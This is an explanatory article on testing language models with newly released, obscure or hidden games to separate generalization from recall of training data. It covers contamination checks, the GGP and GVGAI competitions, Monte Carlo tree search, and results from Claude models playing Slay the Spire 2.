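# Newly Released Games and Environments as Tests of Generalization

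## What is contamination, and why test on new games?

Researchers have used games to measure how well artificial intelligence (AI) systems perceive, plan and learn since before the language models behind today's chatbots existed. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) lists the best-known results, including a program that learned Atari games from the raw screen and others that mastered Go and StarCraft II. Language models are harder to test this way because they learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the public internet, which has walkthroughs, maps and forum threads for nearly every popular game. A model that scores well on such a game may have worked out how to play it, or it may be repeating what other people wrote. One remedy is to test models on games that did not exist, or that outsiders could not see, when developers collected the training data.

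Pokémon Red, a Game Boy role-playing game from the 1990s, shows the problem. Guards block the gates of Saffron City. To get past them, the player has to climb to the roof of a department store in another city, buy a drink from a vending machine and give it to a guard. The link between drink and gate is fairly arbitrary, and people find it by exploring. Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GameBoyWorlds*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 could describe this solution before playing. GPT-5 getting through the gate would therefore be poor evidence that it can explore.

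Imperfectly remembered material can also hurt a model's performance. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model of that name, Gemini met the same thirsty guards and spent many hours looking for tea. Tea opens the gates only in the later remakes of the game and doesn't exist in the version Gemini was playing. For a second run, the model was instructed to disregard its prior knowledge.

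### Recall and generalization

Contamination occurs when the data a model learned from includes a test or material that gives away its answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes: copies of the test files, blog posts and teaching materials that preserve a problem's structure, question sets that developers use in later rounds of training, and deliberate inclusion by developers who want a higher score. With games, the second route matters most, because fans may already have written up every room, item and boss.

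Checking for contamination after the fact is hard. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a systematic review of 55 studies, which concluded that no existing detection method works consistently across types of contamination, levels of access to the model and stages of training. New games appeal to researchers in large part because they could make such checks unnecessary by preventing contamination.

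Researchers hope to measure generalization, which means handling situations that the training data did not cover by applying or recombining what the model learned from other situations. Recall means reproducing what the data did cover. A single chess game can involve both. Every game starts from the same position and people have studied the openings exhaustively, so a model can play its first moves from memory. A few dozen moves later, it may face a position that nobody has written about. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) uses this contrast and reports that models without extended reasoning fell to the level of random play when they had little relevant material to draw on.

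The line between contamination and legitimate prior knowledge is not sharp. A strong chess player in an unfamiliar position still relies on years of study, and we don't consider that cheating. Testing on a new game is meant to rule out knowledge of that particular game, but not general knowledge about games. How much of that general knowledge carries over depends on genre similarity, meaning what the new game has in common with older ones.

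### What makes games useful as tests

A program can score a game without human marking, for example by reading the score in Tetris or measuring how far right Mario got before dying. Thousands of games already exist, and their designers tuned the difficulty of most of them for people.

Games also demand many decisions that depend on each other. A task's horizon is the number of decisions, or the length of time, between an action and the outcome an evaluator judges it by. An adventure game can have a very long horizon, while a quiz question has almost none. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a test built on 34 browser-based adventure games, reports that in recordings of people playing, an average of about 251 steps passed between picking up a piece of information and being able to use it. A step is a single action, such as a mouse click.

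Those recordings also provide a human baseline on the same task, which most tests lack. Thirteen people played the 34 games and finished 97.1% of the time, taking 1,142 steps and 26 minutes on average. The AI players were limited to 1,000 steps, and the best of them finished two of the 34 games. People under the same limit finished about half the time, so that is the fair comparison.

A language model only turns an input into an output, so it cannot play a game by itself. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, repeatedly observing the situation and acting on it. To turn a model into an agent, developers wrap it in a harness, which is software that passes it observations, keeps its notes and history, and carries out its actions. Harnesses differ enormously in how much of the work they do. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on six popular games,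 with and without a harness that could describe the screen in words and keep a memory of past moves. Without the harness, 60% of runs beat a player that pressed buttons at random, compared with 86.7% with it.

A game score therefore measures a model and its harness together. AI companies have shown their models finishing Pokémon games, while Ashok and colleagues found that good models fail at simple tasks such as walking up to a character and starting a conversation. They attribute the difference to harnesses that read information directly from the game's memory, including which map squares the player can walk on.

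### Checks on familiar games

Hu and colleagues used two kinds of check to try to measure how much recall contributes to a score, and the *lmgame-Bench* preprint describes both in detail.

The visual check used Super Mario Bros. The team shuffled the first ten frames of the opening level and asked six models to restore the order, 15 times each. The two best, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an accuracy of about 0.30, against 0.09 for random guessing. Models that did better at this also tended to rank higher in the game, but the correlation (magnitude 0.71 out of a possible 1) was not statistically significant, and the team concluded that visual memorization was negligible. That conclusion seems too confident. With six models, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.81 to pass the usual 5% threshold, so the check could easily have missed a real effect.

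The text check used Ace Attorney, a courtroom drama in which the player wins by spotting contradictions in testimony. Fan transcripts of the game are widely available online. The team asked models to write out the evidence lists and cross-examinations of the first two cases from memory, and a program scored how similar in meaning each attempt was to the real script, where 1 is identical. The real scripts of the two cases score 0.60 when compared with each other, while o3's attempts scored 0.86 and 0.90. Across 11 models, those that reproduced the script more closely also tended to score higher in the game (r = 0.77, p = 0.005).

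How well a model could reproduce the script did not fully explain its score in the game. OpenAI's o1 scored highest, with 26 points, but was only fourth at reproducing the script. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced it slightly better than o1 but scored only 6 points.

The researchers then tried to suppress recall. They replaced the names of characters and items with neutral labels such as "Lawyer 1" and "Evidence A", reworded the background and the key contradictions, told the models to forget what they knew of the game, and required a causal argument for every action. Among the six models they retested, the correlation between script similarity and game score fell from 0.87 to 0.62 and was no longer significant. But 0.62 is still a sizeable correlation, and one that size was likely to miss significance with only six models. Masking weakened the link between memory and score but may not have removed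 it, although the preprint describes the correlation as having disappeared. As further evidence, the researchers report that the new ranking followed the quality of the models' reasoning, but o3, which judged that quality, was also one of the six models tested.

The team did not check the remaining four games (Tetris, 2048, Candy Crush and Sokoban), arguing that they have so many possible positions that overlap with the training data must be negligible. That is reasonable for positions, but the argument doesn't cover strategy advice, which is also widely available online.

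*FlashAdventure* covers much less famous games. Its researchers tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for prior knowledge by asking ten questions about specific moments in five of the games, such as the code for a padlocked case in an escape room. Claude showed no prior knowledge. GPT-4o showed some on three of the ten questions, but all three answers were only partly right. For example, when asked what to do on the main street in a Sherlock Holmes mystery, it correctly placed a boy there and knew that the player could get a newspaper, but it suggested buying the paper in a shop. In the game, the boy hands it over.

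This small amount of knowledge didn't help GPT-4o much. In the same harness, it completed 4.6% of the games' milestones, while Claude completed 6.6%. A model can know a fact about a game and fail to act on it at the right moment, so contamination doesn't always inflate a score. However, the sample was only ten questions and two models, and all the models in these two studies date from 2024 and 2025.

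In a larger and newer check, Ashok and colleagues wrote 100 short factual questions for each of four Pokémon games, all about things a player must know to progress. Two of the games, Red and Crystal, are official releases that people have been writing guides to for decades. The other two, Brown and Prism, are fan-made games built on the official ones, with the same controls and look but new maps and stories. Each model received every question separately, with only the name of the game for context, and people marked the answers.

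| Correct answers out of 100 | GPT-5.6-sol | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (official) | 100 | 97 | 92 | 60 |
| Crystal (official) | 100 | 93 | 94 | 61 |
| Brown (fan-made) | 29 | 8 | 13 | 8 |
| Prism (fan-made) | 29 | 16 | 15 | 16 |

Every model scores far lower on the fan-made games than on the official ones. Claude Opus 5 leads Gemma, a smaller model from Google, by about 35 points on the official games, but the two tie at 12% on the fan-made games. Much of the difference between models on a famous game may come from how much of its documentation each one retained.

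The team then had one agent, running on Gemini 3.6 Flash, play both Red and Brown. In Red, its first goal was to trigger a scene with Professor Oak by trying to leave town, which nothing on the screen suggests doing. Within 100 rounds it had got a Pokémon, beaten its rival and reached the next city, but then its memory failed and it kept going back to choose a second starting Pokémon. In Brown, it wandered around the first town, talked to the residents and never left. Some of that difference may come from the games themselves, because the first Pokémon is hidden in a neighbouring town in Brown but not in Red. Still, the agent's first goal in Red is hard to explain except as recall.

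### Where an unseen game comes from

A game's release date seems to be the simplest guarantee that it is new to a model, because nobody can have written a walkthrough before the game was public, and anyone can look the date up. A model's training cutoff is the date after which nothing entered its training data. A game that first became public after that date is a post-cutoff game for that model, though not necessarily for its successor.

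Training cutoffs are less reliable than release dates. Developers state them as a rough guide for users, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a stated cutoff may cover only the first and largest phase of training, while later phases add newer information. The true cutoff can be a few months later than the stated one. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that many models show several partial cutoffs, one for each phase. The cautious choice is to count only games released after the model, since its cutoff can't be later than its own release. Even then, the agent can still get answers if it has web access or if someone writes hints into its harness.

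Relying on release dates has a second weakness, because a lower score on recent material could mean less exposure or just harder material. Of the 23,777 written puzzles in *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), 254 appeared on or after 1 May 2026, later than the stated cutoffs of six of the nine models tested. The paper treats this slice as "a useful check rather than a decisive test", partly because of this ambiguity. New games have the same problem, which is another reason to compare models with human players.

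Researchers who want an unseen game have three options. They can wait for a new release, but guides start to appear as soon as the game is out, so it stays unseen only for models that already exist. They can write a game themselves and keep it hidden if they like, but designers tend to reuse familiar rules. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed a model screenshots of the 12 games they built for *OmniGameArena*, and it recognized none of them but still described how half of them worked. Researchers can also choose an obscure game, as Ashok and colleagues did with Brown and Prism, but a model may still know something about it. GPT-5.6-sol answered 58 of their 200 questions correctly.

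## How were programs tested on unseen games before language models?

Contamination became a serious worry once models began learning from the public internet. Before that, the knowledge that could spoil a test of general ability came from programmers. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it couldn't play checkers, because its engineers had built it for chess.

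Competitions on a single game encouraged the same specialization. Togelius (2016), in *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!*, describes a car-racing contest in which the early leaders relied on neural networks that had learned to stay on the road. In later years, the strongest entrants mostly programmed that part by hand and used learning only to pick up the shape of the track. The cars improved, but Togelius, who has helped organize several such contests, argues that researchers could learn very little about intelligence in general from the improvement.

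Two series of competitions tried to prevent this by testing programs on games that the programs' developers had never seen. One used board games and the other used simple video games.

### Board games from written rules

General game playing is the design of programs that can play games they were not written for. The idea goes back at least to 1968, but it became an organized field in 2005, when Michael Genesereth's group at Stanford University launched an annual competition at the conference of AAAI, the main American society for AI research. The competition was open to any computer system and offered the winner $10,000 (Genesereth, Love and Pell, 2005, *General Game Playing*).

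At the start of a match, a server sent each program the rules of a game. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Building AI to Play by Any Rules*, the programs had 5 or 10 minutes to study the rules and one minute for each move. Their developers could not step in. Under the schedule in AAAI's *General Game Playing Competition* (2007), each program played about 80 matches over four rounds, and the combined scores decided which programs reached the final.

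The rules arrive in the Game Description Language (GDL), a formal language based on logic. These lines describe part of tic-tac-toe:

```
(role x)
(role o)
(init (cell 1 1 empty))
(init (turn x))
(<= (legal ?p (mark ?row ?col))
    (true (cell ?row ?col empty))
    (true (turn ?p)))
(<= (next (cell ?row ?col ?p))
    (does ?p (mark ?row ?col)))
(<= (goal x 100)
    (line x))
```

The first two lines name the players. The `init` lines set up the starting position, in which the top-left cell is empty and x moves first (the other eight cells need a line each). The arrow `<=` means "if", and words that start with a question mark are variables. The `legal` rule lets a player mark a cell if the cell is empty and it is that player's turn. The `next` rule puts a player's symbol in a cell once the player has marked it. The last rule gives x the full 100 points for completing a line. A complete description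 also has to define a line, pass the turn to the other player, and specify when the game ends and that cells not marked on a turn stay as they were.

Only the keywords, such as `legal` and `next`, have a fixed meaning. Replacing each of the other labels, such as `cell` and `mark`, with a nonsense word wouldn't change the game. A program therefore has to work from the logic of the rules, since it can't count on recognizing tic-tac-toe by its labels.

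The language had limits. In its original form it covered only finite games without dice or hidden cards. A later extension added both.

### Monte Carlo tree search

The winners in 2005 and 2006, Cluneplayer and Fluxplayer, analysed a game's rules to build a formula for scoring positions, then searched ahead for moves that led to high-scoring positions. This approach depends on the program picking out the right features of a game it has just received. The 2007 winner, CadiaPlayer from Reykjavik University, instead used Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many partly random games that begin with it and seeing how they end.

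The program keeps a tree of the positions it has explored and repeats four steps until its time runs out:

1. Starting from the current position, it moves down the tree, choosing at each position a move that has done well so far or that it has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches a position with an untried move, it plays that move and adds the resulting position to the tree.
3. From there it plays random legal moves for every player until the game ends.
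4. It adds the final score to the record of every move it chose on the way down.

Then it plays the move it has tried most often. The usual formula for step 1 picks the move with the highest value of

average score + C × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of times the program has visited the position, n is the number of times it has tried the move, and C is a constant that controls how much it explores. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, C is 1, and the program has visited a position 100 times. It has tried move A 90 times, with an average score of 0.6, and move B 10 times, with an average of 0.5. Move A gets 0.6 + 0.23 = 0.83 and move B gets 0.5 + 0.68 = 1.18, so the program tries B next. If B keeps doing worse, its bonus will shrink with each try and the program will go back to A.

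Random games help estimate how good a position is because a player in a strong position wins more often than one in a weak position, even when both sides move at random. The selection step also improves the estimates over time. It applies to each player in turn, so the search spends more and more of its simulations on the strongest replies it has found for both sides.

This search method suits general game playing because it needs no strategic advice. It uses the legal moves, the effect of each move and the final score, all of which a GDL description supplies. The method works poorly when winning takes a long and exact sequence of moves, because random play will almost never find it.

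CadiaPlayer won again in 2008 and 2012, according to a list of champions kept by UNSW, an Australian university. Ary, which also used Monte Carlo tree search, won in 2009 and 2010. *Recent Advances in General Game* (2018), a survey of work from 2011 to 2014, calls Monte Carlo tree search and its refinements the most influential techniques for both board games and video games. Stanford's competition ran until 2016.

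The competition tested a narrower kind of generality than researchers now look for in language models. A program like CadiaPlayer carries very little from one game to the next. It plays each game by simulating it, and its ability to handle a new one comes mostly from the search its designers wrote.

### Video games with hidden rules

The General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI) brought the idea to video games in 2014. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018), co-written by several of the organizers, describes how the competition worked and surveys its first five years.

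Its designers write games in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), which they built for two-dimensional arcade games. Here is a small invented game in which a hero has to collect every gem while avoiding ghosts:

```
BasicGame
  SpriteSet
    gem   > Immovable
    ghost > RandomNPC
    hero  > MovingAvatar
  LevelMapping
    g > gem
    h > ghost
    A > hero
  InteractionSet
    hero wall  > stepBack
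    ghost wall > stepBack
    gem hero   > killSprite scoreChange=1
    hero ghost > killSprite
  TerminationSet
    SpriteCounter stype=gem  limit=0 win=True
    SpriteCounter stype=hero limit=0 win=False
```

The `SpriteSet` lists the objects, which game designers call sprites, and how they behave. Gems stay put, ghosts wander at random, and the player controls the hero. The `InteractionSet` says what happens when two objects collide. A wall blocks the hero and the ghosts, a gem disappears and earns a point when the hero touches it, and the hero dies on touching a ghost. The `TerminationSet` ends the game with a win when no gems are left and with a loss when the hero is gone. The `LevelMapping` assigns a character to each object, so that a designer can draw a level in plain text:

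```
wwwwwwww
wA...g.w
w.ww.w.w
wg..h..w
wwwwwwww
```

Unlike the programs in the Stanford competition, GVGAI entries never receive the rules. At each step they get the score, the time, the hero's position, the available actions and a list of the other objects, each with a type number and a broad category such as "movable" or "resource". This information doesn't show whether touching a given type of object is good or fatal.

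In the planning track, which was the main part of the competition, a program can learn how a game works from a forward model, a simulator for trying out moves. The program copies the current state of the game, makes a move in the copy and looks at the result. It can discover that ghosts are deadly by walking a copy of the hero into one. Monte Carlo tree search works here too, because the program can use the simulator to play out possible moves, as it could with the written rules in the Stanford competition.

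The time limits are much tighter, with one second to prepare and then 40 milliseconds per move. If a program takes between 40 and 50 milliseconds, the hero does nothing that turn. If it takes longer, it is disqualified. A two-player version, added in 2016, also does not tell the program whether the other player is a rival or a partner.

GVGAI's organizers sorted the games into sets of ten, with five levels per game. Entrants could download the training games and practise on them. Until the deadline, they could also submit programs to a server, which ranked each program on a validation set of games that entrants could not see. A hidden set of test games, whose content the organizers withheld from developers, decided the final ranking. ARC-AGI-3, a test launched in 2026, also scores AI systems on hidden games.

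Entrants who have seen the hidden games can tune their programs to them, so the GVGAI organizers wrote new test games for each edition and released the old ones for training. In 2016, Togelius counted about 60 training games and 20 unseen ones, and by 2018 the collection had grown to 120 single-player and 60 two-player games.

### Results in the planning track

In the first edition, a plain version of Monte Carlo tree search that the organizers supplied as a sample came third out of 18. The winner, OLETS, used a related tree search without the random playouts. YOLOBOT was the most successful entry in the following years, winning four of the single-player events between 2015 and 2018. It first checks whether the game involves chance, then uses Monte Carlo tree search if it does and searches systematically for a winning sequence of moves if it doesn't.

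The best programs rarely won more than about half of their games in a competition set, and most variants of the standard methods struggled to win more than 25% across the whole collection. The tight time limit doesn't explain these results. Perez-Liebana and colleagues describe an experiment in which Monte Carlo tree search received up to 30 times its normal computing budget but improved only slightly, mainly by losing less often rather than by winning more. This would be expected if extra simulations help a program avoid nearby dangers but not reach distant goals. The survey lists games that require high-level planning among the open problems.

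Different programs did best on different games, according to a 2015 study by Nielsen and colleagues cited in Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo's *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018). The 2018 paper examines how much each game reveals about the programs that play it. It uses data from the 2015 competition, in which 23 programs each played all five levels of 49 games five times, for a total of 28,175 attempts.

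Researchers borrowed a technique from educational testing called item response theory. It uses a table of which pupils got which questions right to estimate how able each pupil is, how difficult each question is, and how sharply each question separates strong pupils from weak ones. Here the programs were the pupils and the games were the questions. Stronger programs tended to do better on 148 of the 154 game variants the researchers could analyse, and weaker programs tended to do better on the other six. The researchers had to drop some other variants, including some of the Sokoban-style puzzles, because every program got the same result on them.

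They also proposed a way to distinguish a general program from a specialized one with the same average win rate. If a program wins nearly all the easy games and loses the hard ones, it is probably limited by its overall ability. If it wins some hard games but loses some easy ones, it may be specialized for a particular type of game. An average win rate doesn't show this difference, and language models' scores on collections of games have the same weakness.

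The rankings also depended on the conditions. In one study that Perez-Liebana and colleagues describe, researchers made the simulator inaccurate or sometimes ignored the move a program chose. The simple sample programs rose to the top, while programs that rely on exact search, such as YOLOBOT, did very badly. In another, researchers edited games to lure programs away from the best outcome, and the ranking differed considerably from the official one. Keeping the test games hidden stops entrants from preparing for them, but the choice of games still affects who wins.

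### Learning without a simulator

The learning track, which started in 2017, removed the simulator. Programs had to use reinforcement learning, playing some of a game's levels repeatedly and learning by trial and error from rewards such as points. The organizers then scored them on other levels. From 2018, the organizers gave entrants three games, with two levels of each for training, and kept three more levels of each hidden.

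A 2018 result shows why the choice of hidden levels matters. The organizers included a deep Q-network, a type of neural network known for learning Atari games, as a sample entry. On the first hidden level of one game, which closely resembled a training level, the network averaged 61.5 points, beating the 41.7 of OLETS, which had access to the game's simulator. On the other two hidden levels, the network scored −1 and 0.3, while a player that pressed buttons at random scored 0.2 and −0.1.

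The submitted entries did poorly too. *Reinforcement Learning with Dual-Observation for General Video Game Playing* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports on all five years of the track. At one of the two events in 2019, the random player came first. This ranking exaggerated how badly the entries did, because it considered average score before wins. The runner-up won 20 of its 180 runs, which is still a weak result, while the random player won 9. In 2020, four of the five entries ranked below the random player, and the one that beat it used a method developed by Hu, Wang and colleagues. Nobody entered in 2021.

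The organizers suspected that the hidden levels had been too unlike the training levels. For 2020, they made each hidden level by changing one or several tiles of a training level or by joining halves of two training levels. Programs still had trouble with the hidden levels. In WaterPuzzle, a new game that people find extremely easy, the player fetches a key and takes it to a door. Some of the trained programs won on the training levels but failed on the hidden ones, probably because they had learned a route through a particular maze.

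In another game, GoldDigger, a small change to a level was enough to make a program fail. One deep Q-network averaged 129 points on a training level. When the designers altered the middle of that level, mostly by adding obstacles, the network, which always chose the move it rated highest, got stuck in a corner and its average fell to −1.2. When the team let it sometimes choose other moves, it averaged about 106 on the altered level, so much of what it had learned was apparently still useful.

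Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing*, measured this more systematically. They trained programs on one or two levels of four GVGAI games for 50 million frames, then tested them on all five levels. The table gives win rates for the standard version of their learning algorithm, A2C, after training on two levels. The Zelda and Seaquest results are for the pair of training levels that worked best.

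| Game | Training levels | Wins on those two levels | Wins on the three unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens | 0 and 1 | 97%, 97% | 22%, 0%, 3% |
| Missile Command | 0 and 1 | 100%, 100% | 0%, 2%, 100% |
| Zelda | 0 and 4 | 72%, 77% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Seaquest | 0 and 3 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

Two of the perfect scores on unseen levels need explanation. The last level of Missile Command has more cities than missiles, so the player can't lose it. A player wins Seaquest by staying alive, and the researchers left out one of the three training runs because the program had failed to learn. The Seaquest result is still a real success, but much of it seems to come from the choice of training levels. When the researchers trained the same algorithm on levels 0 and 1 instead, it won 15% of the time on level 3 and 10% on level 4. Divers appear five times as often on level 3, which makes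 it easier to learn that rescuing four at once is worth 1,000 points.

Balla and colleagues think that chance events help programs generalize, up to a point. Missile Command plays out the same way every time, so a program can succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves. In a game with random events, it has to react to what is on the screen. In Zelda, though, programs trained on the two levels that together included every type of enemy could not win at all.

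These experiments tested programs on new levels of games they had already played, not on new games. Hu, Wang and colleagues point out that researchers use "generalize" for both new levels and new games, and that many studies of video game playing cover only new levels. One exception, included in the survey by Perez-Liebana and colleagues, is a study by Braylan and Miikkulainen, who trained programs to predict how objects move and change in 30 GVGAI games. Reusing what a program had learned about objects in one game made its predictions in other games more accurate, partly because the games had similar objects.

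### Language models on the same games

*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) later turned the collection into a test for language models. The software draws each screen as a grid of text characters and translates the VGDL rules into English. The model gets the rules, the grid and the hero's position, and replies with an action. In the standard setup, it gets no record of its earlier moves. It also has no forward model, whereas the original entries had one but were not given the rules.

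The team first ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 118 games with up to five levels each. It won 10.27% of its attempts and never won on 477 of the 540 levels. The team then tested nine models on six games of varying difficulty, running each model 25 times per game. The table shows four of the models along with OLETS, the 2014 winner, which could use the game simulator. The averages are simple means of the six win rates.

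| Win rate | Aliens | Boulder Dash | Escape | Sokoban (generated levels) | Sokoban (human-designed levels) | Zelda | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 0% | 96% | 68% | 4% | 76% | 54% |
| o3-mini | 80% | 0% | 44% | 52% | 0% | 72% | 41% |
| DeepSeek R3.2 | 28% | 0% | 60% | 56% | 24% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| OLETS | 100% | 56% | 68% | 24% | 0% | 76% | 54% |

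Gemini 3 Flash and OLETS, a search program, have the same average but very different strengths. OLETS does better in Aliens, where quick reactions matter, and in Boulder Dash, which combines a puzzle with fast enemies. Gemini does better in Escape and the generated Sokoban levels.

All nine models failed every attempt at Boulder Dash, but this is too little evidence to support Li and colleagues' suggestion that the game may be beyond what language models can do. The newest model tested dates from late 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The setup also made the task harder than necessary, because a model that walked into a wall often got the same prompt on its next turn, with nothing to show that its last move had failed. In losing runs, the models walked into walls for an average of 137 steps in a row, compared with 14 in winning runs. The team also tried giving six of the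 models a history of the game, with mixed results. In Aliens, Llama 3.2's win rate rose from 0% to 52%, while o3-mini's fell from 80% to 52%.

Contamination is a bigger problem here than it was in the original competition. The games, rules and levels have been public for years, so they may well be in a language model's training data. Li and colleagues stress that anyone can use VGDL to generate endless new games, which would help, but the scores above come from the existing ones. The human-designed Sokoban levels come from an existing collection called XSokoban. The four models that won any of the generated levels all did much worse on the human-designed ones, and the other five won no levels of either kind. The drop suggests that those four models weren't simply repeating published solutions, though it isn't strong evidence because the human-designed levels also need longer plans.

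### How different were the hidden games?

Hiding the test games prevented GVGAI entrants from writing special code for them, as the organizers intended. Togelius argues that this makes tuning to particular games impossible. The winners used general methods, and their modest win rates suggest that nobody found a trick that worked everywhere.

Entrants could still tune their programs to the kind of game that VGDL can describe. In every GVGAI game, objects move around a flat, usually grid-based world and affect the game when they collide. Entrants could therefore assume that success depended on reaching or avoiding objects. Several of the successful programs steered their search toward objects they had not yet touched, which helps in almost any arcade game but is not much use in chess. Perez-Liebana and colleagues acknowledge that developers decide what their programs should look for, such as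 harmful objects or items to collect, based on the games they already know, and that a truly new game might depend on something else.

The competition's organizers designed many of the games, and students at universities in Copenhagen and Essex contributed others. Togelius names Boulder Dash, Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Sokoban and Missile Command among the games they were modeled on, so a hidden game could have decades-old rules even if its file was new. This mattered less for the programs of 2014, which were not trained on text about Pac-Man, although their programmers had certainly played it. A hidden game that resembles Pac-Man is a much weaker test for a language model, because its training data includes a great deal of text about Pac-Man.

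The survey also acknowledges that VGDL's simplicity makes it hard to write games that people enjoy or that have complex mechanics, which limits how deep a challenge the games can pose. It proposes letting designers write games in any programming language, as long as the games can exchange moves and observations with the competition's software.

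## How well do models play commercial games released after their training?

The hidden games of the GVGAI competition had to fit a small description language, which kept them simple. Commercial games have no such limit, and their release dates are public. Slay the Spire 2, a single-player card game, has become a popular test because it came out just after some models finished training. The studio Mega Crit released it on 5 March 2026, according to Best of SNO's *Slay the Spire 2 deals another winning hand*. It is in early access, meaning the studio is selling it while still developing it.

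### How the game works

The player picks a character and tries to survive three acts. Each act is a branching map of rooms, one per floor, with a boss at the end, and a complete run covers about 50 floors. On each turn of a fight, the player draws a hand of cards and spends limited energy to play some of them, for example to attack or to gain block, which absorbs damage. The game shows what each enemy will do next, so the player can plan for it. Between fights the player adds cards to the deck, upgrades or removes old ones, and collects relics, which have permanent effects. Dying ends the run, and the next one starts from the first floor with a small, weak deck.

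A run takes several hundred decisions. *AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and Komiyama, 2026) reports about 800 for one of the characters, roughly 85% of them in fights. Some of these decisions matter only much later. The final bosses have a lot of health, and beating them takes a deck whose damage keeps growing during a fight. Such a deck is often very different from one that does well early on, so a card that helps on floor 2 can be a burden on floor 50. *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (Chen and Xie, 2026) reports that, in an early version of a program trained to play the game, the boss of the third act accounted for 7% of decisions and 59% of losses.

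Players can raise the difficulty from Ascension 0 to Ascension 10, and each step adds another handicap. At Ascension 10, the run ends with two bosses in a row. The maps, enemies and card offers change from run to run, so memorizing a route doesn't help.

Three of the five characters available at launch, the Ironclad, the Silent and the Defect, come from the original Slay the Spire. The Regent and the Necrobinder are new, according to a player's notes titled *Slay the Spire 2*. The original is nearly a decade old, so a language model's training data probably includes a great deal of advice about the Ironclad. If its training ended before March 2026, that data includes almost nothing about the Necrobinder. The basic rules, the interface and the harness are the same for both characters, so if a model does much better with the Ironclad, prior knowledge may be the reason.

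The contrast between the Ironclad and the Necrobinder isn't clean, because the Ironclad also meets new enemies and general advice about the original game applies to the Necrobinder too. People also disagree about how much of the sequel is new. Randall argues in *After close to 140 hours with it* that it feels like a true sequel, while a colleague at PC Gamer thought it was closer to a remake. The newsletter writer Bayjinger reports that the most successful players have often spent a thousand hours on the original and think their experience carries over quite directly.

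### A first trial in March 2026

*Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*, a blog post, describes the results of a $100 live stream in which a researcher who works on AI agents had two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, play the game soon after its release. Anthropic had released both models in February, and the evaluation organization METR (2026) published a note on work by Opus 4.6 two days before the game went on sale. Neither model was therefore trained on a guide to the finished game, though their training data may have included a little information from trailers and previews.

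The researcher wrote a small modification that sent the model a text description of the situation at every decision, including the wording of every active effect, so poor visual perception can't explain the results. The prompt also described the rules. The model kept one set of notes for the current run and another that carried over between runs.

The two models played four runs as the Necrobinder and never beat the first boss. The Necrobinder fights alongside a skeletal companion called Osty, and an effect called summon raises Osty's health. Enemy damage uses up the Necrobinder's block first, then Osty's health, then the Necrobinder's health. For example, if a hit of 20 meets 5 block and an Osty with 8 health, Osty dies and the Necrobinder loses 7 health. Osty comes back every turn with 1 health. One of the starting cards deals bonus damage equal to Osty's current health, so summoning improves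 both attack and defence.

The models received a plain English description of this on every turn. They still treated Osty as a background detail, stayed confused about how damage divides between Osty and the player, and never worked out that they should invest in summoning. They were also inconsistent about doom, an effect that kills an enemy whose health is below its doom total. Doom takes effect at the end of the enemy's turn, after it has attacked, but the models sometimes expected enemies to die before attacking. They never recorded the question in their notes or set up a turn to test it.

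Opus then played one run as the Ironclad and reached the boss at the end of the second act, a sandworm that isn't in the original game. The sandworm adds six Frantic Escape cards to the player's deck and starts a timer at 4. The timer drops by one each turn, and playing a Frantic Escape uses one energy and adds one to the timer. The player dies when the timer reaches zero, but the game's description only hints at this. Opus noted that it didn't know what would happen and decided to leave the card alone and watch, to be safe. It died in four turns. Letting the timer run out once is a reasonable way to learn the rule if later runs can use the lesson, but it doesn't fit the aim of playing safely.

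Some of the models' knowledge of the original seems to have hurt their play. They kept turning down new cards, often to keep their decks small. Skipping cards can be right late in a run, but the starting cards are too weak to last through the first act. Other mistakes had little to do with the game being new. Throughout the run, after declining a card reward that stayed on the list, the model would reopen it as if it were a different one and decline it again.

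The researcher concluded that the models perform well when a situation resembles something in their training data and badly when it doesn't. The gap between the two characters fits that view, but it comes from five runs, which also differed in other ways. Sonnet played some of the Necrobinder runs and none as the Ironclad, and it took much worse notes than Opus. Its notes mentioned relics it happened to own, which later misled Opus about which relics Opus had. The Ironclad run also came last, when Opus could probably use its own accurate notes about how enemies attack.

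The Necrobinder may also be harder to play. Chen and Xie's programs learned only by playing this game, so they had no knowledge of the original, yet at Ascension 0 they won 90% of runs with the Ironclad and 73% with the Necrobinder. The Necrobinder being new doesn't explain the difference, because the programs won 87% with the Regent, also a new character, and 68% with the Silent, a returning one. Comparing the Ironclad with the Regent would have come closer to isolating the effect of prior knowledge.

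The models' misreadings are better evidence than how far they got, because they had a description of Osty available and still didn't use it. But one spectator chose which mistakes to report, and nobody recorded how human beginners handled the same fights.

### Results at the easiest difficulty

By July 2026, language models were winning complete runs at Ascension 0. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSTS*, tested how an agent's memory affects its play. Many agents add everything that happens to an ever longer prompt. This one writes a fresh prompt for each decision, using up to five ingredients:

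- fixed instructions
- the format for the type of decision at hand
- the rules for the relevant cards, relics and enemies
- summaries of earlier runs
- short strategy guides, called skills, that apply to the situation

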